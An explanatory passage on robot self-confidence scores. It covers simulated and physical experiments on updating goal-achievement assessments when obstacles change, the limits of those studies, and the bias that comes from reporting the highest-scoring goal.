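In 2023, Conlon and colleagues tested whether a simulated robot makes more deliveries when it uses the score to choose where to go. The robot had to take cargo to one of three goals on a 50-by-50 grid. Hitting too many craters broke the robot, and dust made its movements less predictable. The robot had learned to reach each goal on a map without obstacles, so it had not learned to avoid them.

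The experiment compared three ways of choosing a goal:

- at random
- by the highest GOA score at the start
- by the highest GOA score, with updates during the journey

The robot made 100 attempts with each method in a static environment and another 100 in a changing one, where the obstacles moved at time step 10 without the robot's knowledge. In attempts with updates, the robot recalculated its scores when the number of craters or dust zones in view was very unlikely under its forecast.

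In the static environment, both methods that used the score led to significantly more deliveries than random choice, with no difference between them. In the changing environment, the method with updates did significantly better than the other two, and Conlon and colleagues report no significant advantage for the initial score over random choice. By their test statistics, the choice of method explained about 23% of the variation in success in each environment.

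The initial score was therefore useful only while the map it relied on stayed correct. The same could happen if the delivery truck leaves with a score of 0.5 and then a closed road adds six steps to every route. An arrival now takes 11 penalised steps and returns -100, so the true score against a threshold of 0 is -1. A dispatcher who still sees 0.5 has no reason to call the truck back. A report should include the time of the assessment and the conditions it assumed.

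The experiment doesn't separate the value of the updated score from the value of being able to change goals, because the robot could change goals only when it used updates. A simple rule such as "turn back if there are new craters ahead" might also have helped. Random choice is an easy method to beat. When scores were tied, the robot went to the nearest goal, so some of the benefit may have come from shorter journeys. The world model matched the environment except for the unknown obstacles, whereas a real robot's model would have other errors.

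In a second test, Conlon and colleagues added obstacles during the journey and later removed them, or did the reverse. The average score fell when the task became harder and rose when it became easier. This shows that updates move the score in the right direction, but not that its values are correct.

Choosing the goal with the highest score also introduces a bias. Suppose three goals all have the toy distribution, with a true score of 0.5, and the robot runs ten rollouts for each. Each goal has a 35% chance of having no captures in its rollouts and so scoring 1, which makes the chance that at least one of them scores 1 72%. When that happens, the robot picks a goal that scored 1 and reports complete confidence. It should run new rollouts for the chosen goal before it reports a score.

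### Tests on a physical robot

*Event-triggered robot self-assessment to aid in autonomy adjustment* tested the trigger for updating scores on a small wheeled robot in a laboratory. The robot drove about four metres, 20 times in each of three conditions: over sandbags that its model included, over sandbags that its model left out, and towards a box that unexpectedly blocked its path. The measure that triggers updates was significantly lower in the two unexpected conditions, as intended. These live trials did not compare reported scores with how often the robot finished on time.

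The study measured the score's accuracy in simulation, but only against the same kind of score recalculated at every time step. This comparison shows how out of date a score has become, but not how well it predicts success. More frequent updates reduced the error but took more computing time. Each new assessment took about 46 seconds, while the whole drive was limited to 60 seconds, excluding assessment time. A robot that kept moving while it calculated could be close to its goal, or already stuck, before the new score was ready.

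Israelsen and colleagues cite the 255-participant truck experiment and later studies, including one with a physical robot, in which reports helped human operators supervise robots.

Better predictions don't always lead to better actions. *World Models Dream of Success* (2026) describes training that makes a world model more sensitive to failure. The training raised recall, measured three-quarters of the way through a run, from 53% to 70% at a false-positive rate of 10%, although the test runs were also in the training data. Using the predicted values to choose among several candidate actions produced no statistically significant improvement in a robot's success rate.
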